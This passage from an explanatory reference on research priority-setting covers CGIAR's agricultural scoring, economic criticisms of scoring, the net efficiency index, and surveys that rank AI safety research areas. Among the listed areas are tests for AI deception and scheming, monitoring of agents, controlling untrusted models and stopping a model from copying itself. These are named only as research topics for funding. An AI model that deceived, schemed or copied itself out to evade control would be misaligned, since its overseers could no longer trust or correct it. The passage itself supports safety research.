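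These three measures depend on the size of a zone, but the CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee also wanted to account for how severe each zone's problems were. It considered more than 20 further factors and kept nine, which it called modifiers. It published the effect of each modifier at a weight of 0.5. The table shows these effects for two regions, in points out of a world total of 1,000.

| Modifier | What raised a zone's priority | Sub-Saharan Africa | Asia |
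|---|---|---|---|
| Yield gap | Yields already close to their potential | −12 | +24 |
| Malnutrition | A larger share of people malnourished | +35 | +2 |
| Income | Lower GDP per person | +19 | +40 |
| Urgency | Faster growth in production needed | +18 | −20 |
| Deforestation | More forest lost each year | +48 | −89 |
| Soil | Greater risk of soil degradation | −16 | +43 |
| Research capacity | Fewer scientists | +29 | −46 |
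| Country size | Smaller countries | +22 | −52 |
| Food imports | A larger projected need for food aid | +16 | −38 |

Even the direction of a modifier required judgment. The committee gave priority to zones where yields were already near their potential, because raising that potential takes the kind of basic research that the CGIAR was good at. Another planner might have preferred zones with a wide gap between actual and potential yields, where farmers could gain a lot from existing knowledge. The committee acknowledged that income could also be weighted either way, since richer areas tend to have stronger national research systems to work with.

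To apply a modifier, the committee converted it to a rating m between 0 and 1 for each zone. In algebra, its procedure comes to

new share = B × [1 + w × (m − M)]

where B is the zone's baseline, w is the modifier's weight, and M is the average rating for all zones, weighted by their baselines. A zone gains if its rating is above average, and others lose the same total amount.

The committee illustrated this with income, treating each region as a single zone. GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa was $294, or 16% of the $1,847 in Latin America, the richest region. Africa's rating was therefore 0.84, compared with an average of about 0.57. With a weight of 0.5, Africa gained about 25 points on its baseline of 182. Asia gained about 51, while Latin America lost 61 and West Asia and North Africa lost 15.

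### How high should the weights be?

The committee gave all nine modifiers the same weight. It reasoned that if weights could differ, special interests would campaign for more weight on whichever modifier helped their own region.

Equal weights do not give the modifiers equal influence. If a rating hardly varies between zones, m is always close to M and the modifier changes little, whatever its weight. Deforestation and soil degradation both represented sustainability, but giving them more weight had opposite effects on Asia's share. It fell to 14.9% when the committee raised the weight on deforestation to 2 and left the others at 0.5, and was 52.5% when the committee did the same with soil degradation. A donor who asked for more emphasis on sustainability, without specifying which modifier to raise, could have ended up with either result.

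The CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee also tested common weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It compared the results with its estimate of actual spending in 1991 and recommended targets for 1998. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Region | Baseline | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | 1991 spending | 1998 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18.2 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 47.4 | 43 | 39 |
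| West Asia and North Africa | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 13 | 11 |
| Asia | 53.0 | 46.4 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 29 | 33 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 21.4 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 15 | 17 |

McCalla and Ryan report that the first runs used weights of 1 and implied regional budgets substantially different from the existing ones. The committee then tested lower weights and agreed not to go above 0.5. Given this order, its members may have disliked the first results and lowered the weights to bring them closer to the existing budgets.

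The published figures do not support that suspicion. To match the scores, about 5% of the 1991 budget would have had to move between regions at a weight of 1, and about 14% at a weight of 0.5. A committee that wanted to defend existing budgets should therefore have kept the weights at 1. The first runs may have used earlier data or different estimates of spending, which would explain why McCalla and Ryan remember a large mismatch.

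The committee said it limited the weights because larger ones would give the modifiers too much influence compared with the baseline. At a weight of 0.5, the nine modifiers together reduced the share for Asia's humid subtropics, the zone with the most valuable farm production of all 21, from 95 points to 27. A modifier's effect is proportional to its weight, so a weight of 1 would have doubled the loss from 68 points to 136, giving the zone a negative share of research money. The published regional totals for a weight of 1 are consistent with treating such negative shares as zero.

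Prudence is therefore a reasonable explanation for a limit below 1, but it does not explain why the limit was 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.7. The committee may also have been influenced by its worry that international research had achieved less than expected in sub-Saharan Africa. The method did not account for the chance that research would succeed, but a lower weight moved money towards Asia, as an explicit estimate of success might also have done. If the committee's doubts about Africa did influence the limit, the calculation did not show them.

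Existing budgets did influence the committee's recommendations, though at a later stage. Its 1998 targets would have moved 6% of the budget between regions, less than half of what a weight of 0.5 implied, with the rest to follow by about 2010. Moving gradually made sense for institutes with buildings and staff in particular places. The committee was more conservative about crops. Wheat and barley received 10.8% of the money and had a modified value of 6.7%, and maize received 9.7% against 6.1%, but the committee recommended maintaining current efforts on every cereal, at least for the next few years. Its reasons, such as the large returns from past wheat research, came from its members' judgment and not from the scores.

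Alston and colleagues would not object to the committee looking at results before settling on weights. They think policymakers can hardly choose sensible weights any other way, because nobody knows what a weight means until they see how it affects the ranking. They admit that this makes the process somewhat circular.

### What the committee gained

McCalla and Ryan considered transparency one of the method's main attractions. Scientists and donors could see which concerns the committee had included and how much weight each one had. They could also try other weights, because the committee chose the factors separately from the weights. Since the committee published the effect of every modifier, readers can still remove one, reverse its direction or double its weight, and work out the result.

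A fixed total also imposed some discipline, because committee members who raised one region's share could see which other regions would get less. The organization's advisers and donors kept changing, and McCalla and Ryan hoped the method would let later members find out why their predecessors had made a decision. They also thought its goals were easier to grasp than economic surplus, which they called "obscure to all but economists".

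The committee acknowledged that this openness tempts people to choose the weights that give the result they want, since they can see the effect of each one. It also feared that people would trust the numbers too much.

The model could rank regions and commodities but not kinds of research, so the committee had to use its own judgment to divide spending among plant breeding, farming systems, natural resources, policy research and training. The committee also could not compare farming with forestry and fisheries, because it had given each a different baseline. Being unable to rank kinds of research would matter more in alignment than it did in agriculture, since interpretability, evaluations and theory are all kinds of research.

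### The economists' objections

In 1995 Alston and colleagues concluded that most of the scoring studies agricultural researchers had done since the 1960s violated basic principles of setting research priorities. They included the CGIAR exercise and "some of our own" in this criticism.

One of their complaints was that planners counted the same thing twice by using overlapping criteria. They cited the CGIAR's use of both production value and usable land, which they called highly correlated, but in the committee's data the correlation between the two across the 21 zones is only about 0.12. The objection would have been stronger against production value and the number of poor people, which have a correlation of about 0.76. Even then, the committee could reply that it wanted the number of poor people in a place to count in its own right, whatever the harvest there was worth.

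The objection to crude proxies is harder to answer. Some planners gave extra points to crops that employ many people, on the assumption that research would help those workers. But if people buy only a little more of a crop when its price falls, higher yields let farmers grow all they can sell with less labor. The more people the crop employs, the more of them may lose their jobs, so the planner would be adding points for a harm.

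Planners also added factors that they should have multiplied. Suppose experts rate two programs from 0 to 10 on the size of the possible benefit, the chance of success and the likely adoption. The first program gets 10, 10 and 0, and the second gets 6 on all three. Adding the ratings ranks the first program higher, by 20 to 18, although nobody will use its results. Multiplying them gives 0 and 216. Addition makes sense for separate benefits, such as higher incomes and cleaner rivers, because a program can be worth funding for either one, but not for the conditions that a single benefit depends on.

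Alston and colleagues also thought that planners read too much into the scores. The scores are ordinal at best, meaning they can rank programs but cannot show how far apart they are. A score of 80 for rice and 40 for wheat does not mean that rice research is twice as good or deserves twice the money. They advised research systems that could not estimate economic benefits even roughly to use structured discussion instead of scoring.

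### The choice of units

Adding quantities in different units can produce a meaningless ranking, even when a planner has chosen good criteria and careful weights. Suppose program A would produce $10 million in benefits and help 2,000 poor people, while program B would produce $8 million and help 5,000. The funder gives the dollar benefits a weight of 0.7 and the number of poor people helped a weight of 0.3.

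If the planner counts money in millions and people in thousands, A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and B scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, so A wins. If the planner keeps the same programs and weights but counts people in hundreds, A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 and B scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 50 = 20.6, so B wins.

The units determine how much money the funder would give up to help one more person. In the first calculation, helping a thousand people adds as much to the score as about $430,000, or $430 per person. In the second, helping a hundred people adds that much, so each person counts for about $4,300. Program B helps 3,000 more people than A and produces $2 million less, so it is the better choice if helping one person is worth more than about $670. The funder needs to decide whether it is, because the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a different answer in each calculation.

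Planners often try to avoid the problem by dividing every figure by the largest one in its column, so that all criteria run from 0 to 1. Program A then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and B scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. Suppose somebody then proposes program C, which would produce $1 million and help 50,000 people. The largest figure in the second column is now 50,000, so A's score falls to 0.71 and B's to 0.59. Adding C moves A above B, even though C itself ranks last. In a similar example with three programs, Alston and colleagues used raw numbers, rescaled numbers and simple ranks, and obtained four different orderings.

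*Research Evaluation and Priority Assessment at the International Crops Research Institute* (Ndjeunga and Bantilan 2009) describes how ICRISAT scored research themes for its 1994–1998 plan on economic efficiency, equity, international reach and sustainability. The institute rescaled the four criteria, weighted them equally, and worked out what the weights implied in ordinary units. A theme's total rose by 0.25 if its ratio of net benefits to costs rose by 12.5, or if its sustainability rating rose by one step on a scale from 1 to 5. One step on a subjective scale therefore counted for as much as an extra $12.50 of net benefit for every dollar spent. Stating the trade-off this way lets research managers see it and argue about whether it is reasonable.

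The institute soon dropped the method. Ndjeunga and Bantilan report that the institute's core funding shrank between 1999 and 2002, leaving too little time and money for such a rigorous exercise. The institute and its partners ranked themes by their average scores instead.

### The net efficiency index

Alston and colleagues proposed a formula for planners who want to score programs but can't afford a full economic study. They call it the net efficiency index:

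N = A × p × E(y) × P × Q / R

P is the price of the crop and Q is the quantity farmers produce, so P × Q is the value of the harvest. E(y) is the expected proportional rise in yield, or fall in cost per ton, if the research succeeds and every farmer uses the results. The probability of success is p, and A is the largest share of farmers likely to adopt the results. R is the cost of the research. The numerator is a rough estimate of the yearly benefit, and dividing it by R gives the yearly benefit per dollar of research.

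Suppose a country's maize harvest is worth $200 million a year. A $2 million research program has a 50% chance of developing varieties that raise yields by 10%, and 40% of farmers would adopt them. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $4 million a year, and N is 2. The cassava harvest is worth only $50 million a year, but a $1.5 million program has a 60% chance of raising yields by 30%, and half of farmers would adopt the new varieties. The expected benefit is $4.5 million a year, and N is 3, so cassava ranks first.

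A planner who used congruence would reach the opposite conclusion. The formula can be written as

N = [A × p × E(y)] × [PQ/R]

Congruence keeps only PQ/R, the value of the harvest per dollar of research. This is 100 for maize and 33 for cassava, so the planner would consider maize underfunded and move money towards it. The planner would miss the difference in A × p × E(y), which is 0.02 for maize and 0.09 for cassava. These three factors make up research opportunity. Plant breeders can judge p and E(y), and people who work with farmers can judge A.

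The index also makes it easier to include other objectives. To give extra weight to small farms, a planner can multiply N by the share of the crop that they grow. Each objective is then measured as a share of the same dollar benefit, so changing the units cannot change the ranking. Suppose poor households would receive $1 million of program A's $10 million benefit and $3.2 million of program B's $8 million. With a weight of 0.7 on the total benefit and 0.3 on the poor households' share, A scores 7.3 and B about 6.6. The weights also have a clear meaning, because a dollar that goes to a poor household counts for 1 and any other dollar counts for 0.7.

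Alston and colleagues still consider N a shortcut that gives only an ordinal ranking. N leaves out when the benefits arrive, and it applies only to the level of spending the experts had in mind when they estimated p and E(y).

### What the symbols would mean for alignment

A funder can adapt the index to an alignment agenda by replacing the value of the harvest with the expected harm that the research is meant to prevent.

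| Symbol | For a crop | For an alignment agenda |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price per ton | How bad the harm would be if it happened |
| Q | Tons produced | How likely the harm is |
| E(y) | Rise in yield if the research succeeds and all farmers adopt | Share of the expected harm prevented if the research succeeds and all developers adopt |
| p | Chance that the research succeeds | Chance that the researchers achieve a result they specified in advance |
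| A | Largest share of farmers likely to adopt | Share of the risk that comes from developers likely to adopt |
| R | Cost of the research | Cost of the research, including computing |

P and Q are the most disputed of these quantities, but a funder can often do without them. P × Q is the same for all agendas that address misalignment, so it doesn't affect their order. The funder can rank these agendas by A × p × E(y) / R, the share of the risk that each is expected to remove per dollar. The funder still needs P and Q to compare these agendas with work on a different risk, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

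Suppose a $20 million monitoring program has a 60% chance of producing a method that would prevent 10% of the expected harm if every developer used it. If developers responsible for 80% of the risk would use it, the program would remove 4.8% of the expected harm, or 0.24% per million dollars. A $5 million theory program has only a 5% chance of success, but its result would prevent half of the harm if every developer used it, and developers responsible for half of the risk would. It would remove 1.25%, or 0.25% per million dollars. With these invented numbers, the two programs are almost equal. But if another expert puts the theory program's chance of success at 1%, monitoring removes nearly five times as much harm per dollar, and at 20%, theory removes about four times as much. Experts could easily disagree by that much about research that few people have tried.

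They need a definition of success to estimate p. "Progress in interpretability" is too vague, but they could estimate the chance that researchers will, within five years, detect deliberate deception in a leading model at least 90% of the time with few false alarms. The definition also affects E(y), because an easier target is more likely to be met but prevents less harm. The same group should therefore agree on one definition before anyone estimates either number.

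If four of five developers adopt a method, A is 0.8 only if all five pose the same risk. The developer that refuses may have the most dangerous systems, in which case A could be well below 0.5.

Some agendas do not fit the formula well. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability prevents no harm unless somebody acts on the finding, so its E(y) depends on what developers and governments would do with it. Agricultural planners had similar trouble with soil science and socioeconomic research, which do not raise the yield of any particular crop. Alston and colleagues suggest calculating the index where people can make reasonable estimates and ranking the other programs through structured discussion. But as NAARM notes, planners who rank two groups of programs by different methods cannot use the scores to divide money between the groups. A funder who scored monitoring but only discussed evaluations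 would still have to decide how much each should get.

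## A scored ranking of AI safety research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) used a simple scoring model to rank areas of AI safety research. Experts rated each area on two criteria, and the researchers multiplied the average ratings. The ranking is meant to show funders where another dollar would reduce risk the most.

### How the survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped in 20 categories. They picked papers as examples of each area and invited 515 researchers, starting with the papers' lead authors. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. About half of those who described their jobs were academics, and 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science.

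Respondents chose the categories they knew best and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on tractability, was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

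An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either criterion, and ranked the other 76.

The missing areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. They are missing because few respondents chose to rate them, so their absence doesn't indicate how valuable they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists ways of measuring the automation of AI research among the most urgent directions.

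### What came out on top

The table shows the published top 15, with the number of raters in parentheses.

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
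| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of agents behave | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
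| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
| 11 | Safety in multi-agent interactions | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason | 17.50 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| 13 | Validating interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Better methods and metrics for evaluation | 17.40 | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

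O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both criteria, but the areas ranked 11 and 12 average below 4 on tractability. The table shows the 15 areas with the highest products. Applying the stated rule would replace those two with the areas ranked 16 and 19, which are communication between AI agents and designing AI for people with differing values.

Understanding how language models reason also appears in a separate list of nine areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance. Six of the nine are about security. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), has the widest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The others are:

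- securing the supply chain for hardware and software (4.57 and 3.00)
- stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere (4.00 and 2.75)
- encrypting and storing weights safely (4.50 and 3.25)
- running models inside protected hardware (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting tampered models or data (4.00 and 3.00)

The remaining two are eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to recover information a model has learned but does not include in its output (4.25 and 3.25), and iterated distillation and amplification, which uses weaker AI systems to train stronger ones (4.00 and 3.22).

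For the security areas, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programs of more than $10 million over two to five years. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask survey respondents whether a larger sum would work. A problem could be rated 2.75 for tractability because it needs $100 million or because money cannot solve it.

The next table groups areas from the survey under the five agendas used earlier in this reference and averages the scores within each. Dangerous-capability evaluations include three areas (ranked 2, 3 and 5), and monitoring includes two (ranked 4 and 15). Interpretability, scalable oversight and theoretical foundations use the survey's own categories.

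| Agenda | Areas | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 19.8 | 2–5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 18.4 | 4–15 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 13–60 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 11.8 | 32–69 |
| Theory | 6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 45–72 |

Theory ranks last here, although it was the most understaffed of the five in the congruence calculation. Interpretability is too varied for its average to mean much. Validating interpretability methods ranks 13th, while analyzing the features and circuits inside a network ranks 60th.

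In the survey's summary, O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" within two years, citing high promise and strong consensus. But none of the five areas in the scalable oversight category ranks above 32nd. They may have meant tools for overseeing AI agents, which rank fourth, but a funder who read only the summary could easily fund the wrong area.

### How much one rater can change

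Only three people rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, with two giving a 5 and one a 4. If one of them had rated the area a point lower, its promise score would fall from 20.22 to 18.78 and its rank from second to fifth. The top area would fall to third if one of its three importance raters had chosen 4 instead of 5. Six of the top ten areas had four or fewer importance ratings.

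The score for detecting hidden capabilities is more stable because it had 16 raters. One lower rating for importance would reduce it by 0.27 points and move the area down one place. But if these 16 people were a random sample of experts, and their two ratings were independent, the published variances would imply a standard error of about 0.8 points. The range within one standard error of the score includes every area from fifth place to tenth.

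The real uncertainty is larger, because nine in ten of the invited researchers did not take part and a different group rated each category. If people who work on evaluations give 5s more freely than people who work on theory, the ranking will favor evaluations even if the two groups hold the same views.

Averages also hide disagreements. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, which are systems that their builders could prove to be safe. This theory area ranks 45th, with an average importance of 3.92. Only two sets of ratings fit the published mean and variance. In both, eight or nine of the 12 raters gave it a 4 or 5, the rest gave it a 1 or 2, and nobody chose 3. A funder would learn more from the two sides' arguments than from the average.

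### What the product measures

Multiplying the two ratings is sensible, as it is in the efficiency index, because funding work on a vital problem that nobody can advance is a poor use of money. But the choice makes little difference here, since adding the two averages instead would leave the same ten areas at the top, with one more tied for ninth place. Because the scale starts at 1, an area where money would achieve nothing can still score up to 5 for promise, when it should score zero.

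The ratings are also ordinal, the weakness that Alston and colleagues criticized in agricultural scoring. A 5 for importance means the rater strongly agrees that solving the problem would significantly reduce severe harm, so it may reflect certainty rather than a large effect. A rater who is sure that a method would prevent 5% of the harm could reasonably choose 5, while a rater who thinks a different method would probably prevent half of it could reasonably choose 4.

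The scores therefore cannot be read as proportions. The congruence calculation left open whether interpretability is 15 times as promising as theory, as its larger staff would imply. Interpretability's average score is 1.3 times theory's, but that ratio does not show how promising the two are relative to each other.

The definition of severe harm groups an accident that would kill 200 people with human extinction. Respondents could still give extinction more weight, but they were not asked to.

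Importance combines three terms of the efficiency index: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much of it successful research would prevent. The statement is also conditional on the solutions being implemented, which in effect sets adoption at 100% for every area. A monitoring tool that AI companies would gladly install therefore gets no advantage over one they would refuse because it slows their products.

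The tractability score covers the chance of success at a fixed cost of $10 million, but it defines success differently from the importance score. Respondents rated the importance of resolving an area's core challenges, but for tractability they rated the chance of making significant progress on those challenges in two years. Suppose $10 million would reliably take researchers a tenth of the way to solving a vital problem. A respondent who considers a tenth significant could give the area a 5 on both criteria, for the maximum score of 25, which is the same score it would get if the money would solve the whole problem.

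The ranking accounts for current spending only indirectly. The tractability statement refers to an "additional" investment, which rightly focuses respondents on the next $10 million rather than on all past spending. But respondents had to estimate how much each area already received, and these amounts differ greatly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified AI safety papers by subject and found that agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related work on understanding models also declined, but still made up 32.5% in 2025. If spending is roughly as uneven as publication, another $10 million would change agent foundations far more than interpretability.

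The score has no term for side effects either. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers build more capable systems and so cancel out its safety benefits. The score also doesn't account for when the benefits would arrive, except through the two-year limit on tractability.

### Why evaluation beats theory

O'Brien and colleagues chose $10 million and two years because funders often make decisions on roughly that scale. They acknowledge that this puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage.

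The tractability statement suits evaluations very well. A team can write a new test for dangerous capabilities within months, and the finished test is itself a measurable advance. Theorists may spend two years looking for the right definition of a problem and have little to show for it, even if the work is going well. The word "measurable" in the statement lowers theory's score further.

The sum may also be too large for theory. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $10 million pays for 20 people for two years, while the catalogue used earlier lists only about 44 people in the theory agendas. Respondents could reasonably have doubted that the field could find 20 more good theorists so quickly. For security hardware, $10 million may be too little to develop it.

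This framing explains only part of the result. If every theory area had the same average tractability as the dangerous-capability evaluations, 4.28, the highest-ranked theory area, verifiable architectures, would rise from 45th place to 18th. It would still fall outside the top 15 because respondents also rated theory as less important. The two-year limit should not have affected those importance ratings, since the importance statement sets no deadline and assumes success.

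The deadline matters even less at the very bottom of the ranking. Research there focuses on double descent, a puzzling pattern in how neural networks' errors change as the networks grow. It scored 3.33 for tractability but only 2.00 for importance. Its three raters thought researchers could make progress on it but doubted that this would prevent much harm.

### Later and earlier rankings

The closest successor to the 2025 survey covers AI security, including government policy, rather than alignment. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of 68 possible projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each. The formula was

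cost-effectiveness = importance / [effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

If four groups are already working on a problem, a fifth gets credit for one fifth of its importance. This accounts for current work, which the 2025 survey did not do. The measure is crude, because it counts a group of three people the same as a group of 300 and leaves out confidential projects inside companies.

Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had read. The new values specify how much each step is worth, which ordinal ratings don't, but the conversion can reverse a ranking. In the 2025 survey, detecting hidden capabilities had a higher average importance than verifiable architectures, 4.38 against 3.92. On the converted scale it would score 49, and verifiable architectures would score at least 58, because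 more than half of that area's raters gave it a 5. Neither scale is obviously correct, and the choice depends on how much more a funder thinks "strongly agree" should count than "agree".

The new scale also lets a single rater change a ranking substantially. An online library of AI security resources came first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. The published average and standard deviation imply that 12 people rated it and only one gave it a 5. If that person had chosen 4, its importance would drop to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to 0.33, and the library would fall out of the top ten.

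The top ten projects for importance are almost entirely different from the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems scored highest for importance, at 46.89, but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. By the published scores, only the development of methods for assessing the security of AI companies and their systems is in both top tens. The paper also includes a risk management framework for AI agents in both, but that project ranks 11th for importance.

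Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while effort multiplied by existing work varies by a factor of several hundred. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends mainly on the estimates of effort and the count of existing projects. Irregular, one of the organizations behind the study, sells security testing and auditing, and the projects closest to its business ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the results.

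The two surveys used different methods but gave similar results for confidential computing, which runs AI models inside protected hardware. In 2025 it scored 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability. In 2026 it ranked fourth of 20 projects for importance and last for cost-effectiveness. Agreement between two small groups of experts is better evidence than an exact rank in either survey.

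Other recent exercises have set priorities without scoring research. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks but deliberately did not assess how feasible it would be to reduce them. They suggest a separate study to rate possible measures against those risks for effectiveness and tractability. Casper and Mindermann collected comments from more than 100 conference participants in 13 countries and made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area of research.

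O'Brien and colleagues call their survey the first to quantify expert judgment across a comprehensive set of technical areas. An earlier and narrower survey, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, had already asked alignment researchers how promising different directions were relative to one another. The researchers predicted their community's overall views quite accurately, so a funder may learn little more from polling them again than from asking any well-informed researcher. They also doubted that existing agendas cover all the plausible approaches, and a ranking of existing agendas cannot show which approaches are missing. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested 16 directions that were not among its 105.

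### What a funder can infer

O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as directional and as "one piece of evidence among many, rather than as ground truth". They received fewer responses than they had aimed for. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents favored their own fields. They also note that new problems, such as those raised by reasoning models, had appeared by the time they published.

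They still think a rough ranking is better than none. Without one, they argue, funders may support the most visible laboratories and the most fashionable approaches, and overlook less prominent work that would achieve more. This is a fair defense, especially as they published the number of raters behind each score, so readers can see which scores rest on only a few.

A funder can put some trust in the large differences between areas with many raters. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, with little disagreement, and it scored 19.70. Ten rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses one AI system's judgments to train another, and it scored 8.68. Only a very different group of respondents would reverse that order. The difference between second and ninth place is much weaker evidence, because those areas had only three and four raters.

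Ruttan would also have advised trusting the tractability ratings more than the importance ratings. Machine learning researchers are well placed to judge what $10 million could achieve in their own fields. They are less qualified to judge how much harm a solution would prevent, and only 7% of the respondents who described their expertise worked mainly on policy or governance. A funder could keep the tractability ratings and get estimates of importance from somebody else.

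The scores also don't show how to divide a budget. A foundation with $100 million might reasonably put its first $10 million into monitoring or dangerous-capability evaluations. The survey did not cover the value of a second $10 million in the same area, which could achieve much less. Other funders may also have already supplied the first $10 million, since the ratings predate the rapid growth in spending in 2025 and 2026.

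## Economic surplus: estimating the benefit of each program

The net efficiency index is a shortcut for economic surplus analysis, which starts from the market for a crop. The full analysis gives a program's benefit in money, so a planner can compare it with the cost of the research.

### Supply, demand and surplus

If a shopper would pay up to $5 for a sack of potatoes and the price is $3, the shopper gains $2 from buying it. A farmer who can grow the sack for $1.80 gains $1.20 from selling it. Economists add up these gains for everyone in the market. They call the buyers' total consumer surplus and the farmers' total producer surplus.

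The demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, and the supply curve shows how much farmers would grow. The market settles at the price where the two quantities are equal. Elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to the price. If people buy 0.5% more when the price falls by 1%, the elasticity of demand is 0.5.

Research changes the supply curve by lowering costs. Suppose a new potato variety raises yields by 10% but needs extra fertilizer, which adds 4% to the cost of each hectare. The cost per ton falls by about 5.5%, because 1.04 divided by 1.10 is 0.945. Farmers then offer more potatoes at every price, and the price falls until people buy the larger harvest. Farmers gain only if their cost per ton falls by more than the price.

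For a crop that a country neither imports nor exports, the formulas that Alston and colleagues give come to

Z = K × e / (e + n)

total gain = P × Q × K × (1 + 0.5 × Z × n)

P × Q is the value of the harvest, and K is the saving per ton as a proportion of the original price. e and n are the elasticities of supply and demand, and Z is the proportional fall in the price. P × Q × K is the saving on the existing harvest. The term in brackets adds a little for the extra tons that people buy at the lower price.

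With a harvest worth $100 million, K = 0.10, e = 1 and n = 0.5, the price falls by 6.7% and people buy 3.3% more. The total gain is about $10.2 million a year. Replacing K with Z outside the brackets gives the consumers' share, about $6.8 million. Farmers get the other $3.4 million.

Elasticities strongly affect who gains but barely change the total. If n is 0.2, as it might be for a staple food, consumers get $8.4 million of a $10.1 million gain. If n is 5, they get $1.7 million of $10.4 million. A planner who only wants the total can therefore multiply the value of the harvest by K, which is roughly what the efficiency index does.

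The shape of the supply shift matters more. The formulas assume that every farmer saves the same number of dollars per ton. If every farmer instead saves 10% of their own costs, the farms with the lowest costs save very little. In the original example, with a straight supply curve that starts at zero, the total gain drops to about $5.2 million. Consumers gain $7.0 million, and farmers lose $1.8 million because the price falls by more than most of them save. Planners usually have to assume one shape or the other. If they assume the same one for every crop, the choice can halve all the estimated benefits without changing the ranking much.

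Trade spreads the gains across borders. Suppose the country exports half of its harvest, and foreigners' demand for its exports has an elasticity of 5. The price then falls by only 2.7%. Domestic farmers gain about $7.6 million and domestic consumers gain $1.3 million. Other countries gain a net $1.4 million, since their consumers save more than their farmers lose. If the country that does the research is an importer, other countries have a net loss, because their farmers lose more than their consumers gain.

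Foreign farmers may also adopt the new technology, which economists call a technology spillover. Their adoption lowers the world price further. Consumers everywhere benefit, but the exporting country that paid for the research loses part of its gain to its competitors. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore value the research differently from a donor who counts the benefits to everyone.

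### From a yield gain to a return on research

The formulas give the yearly gain if the research succeeds and every farmer uses the result. To get the expected gain, the planner multiplies K by the chance of success and by the adoption rate, as in the efficiency index. With a 50% chance of success and 40% adoption, K falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the expected gain falls to about $2.0 million a year.

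The planner then compares this gain with the cost of the research. Suppose the program costs $1 million a year for five years, and farmers benefit for the following 20 years. If each year's delay reduces the value of a dollar by about 5%, the benefits are worth $19.6 million today and the costs $4.3 million. The difference, about $15 million, is the net present value. Dividing it by the cost gives about $3.50 of net benefit for each research dollar.

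The planner also has to estimate what would happen without the research. CGIAR's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, part of an online guide to setting priorities for banana research, calls this the counterfactual and measures all benefits against it. If a disease is spreading, a program that only keeps yields from falling can still produce a large benefit.

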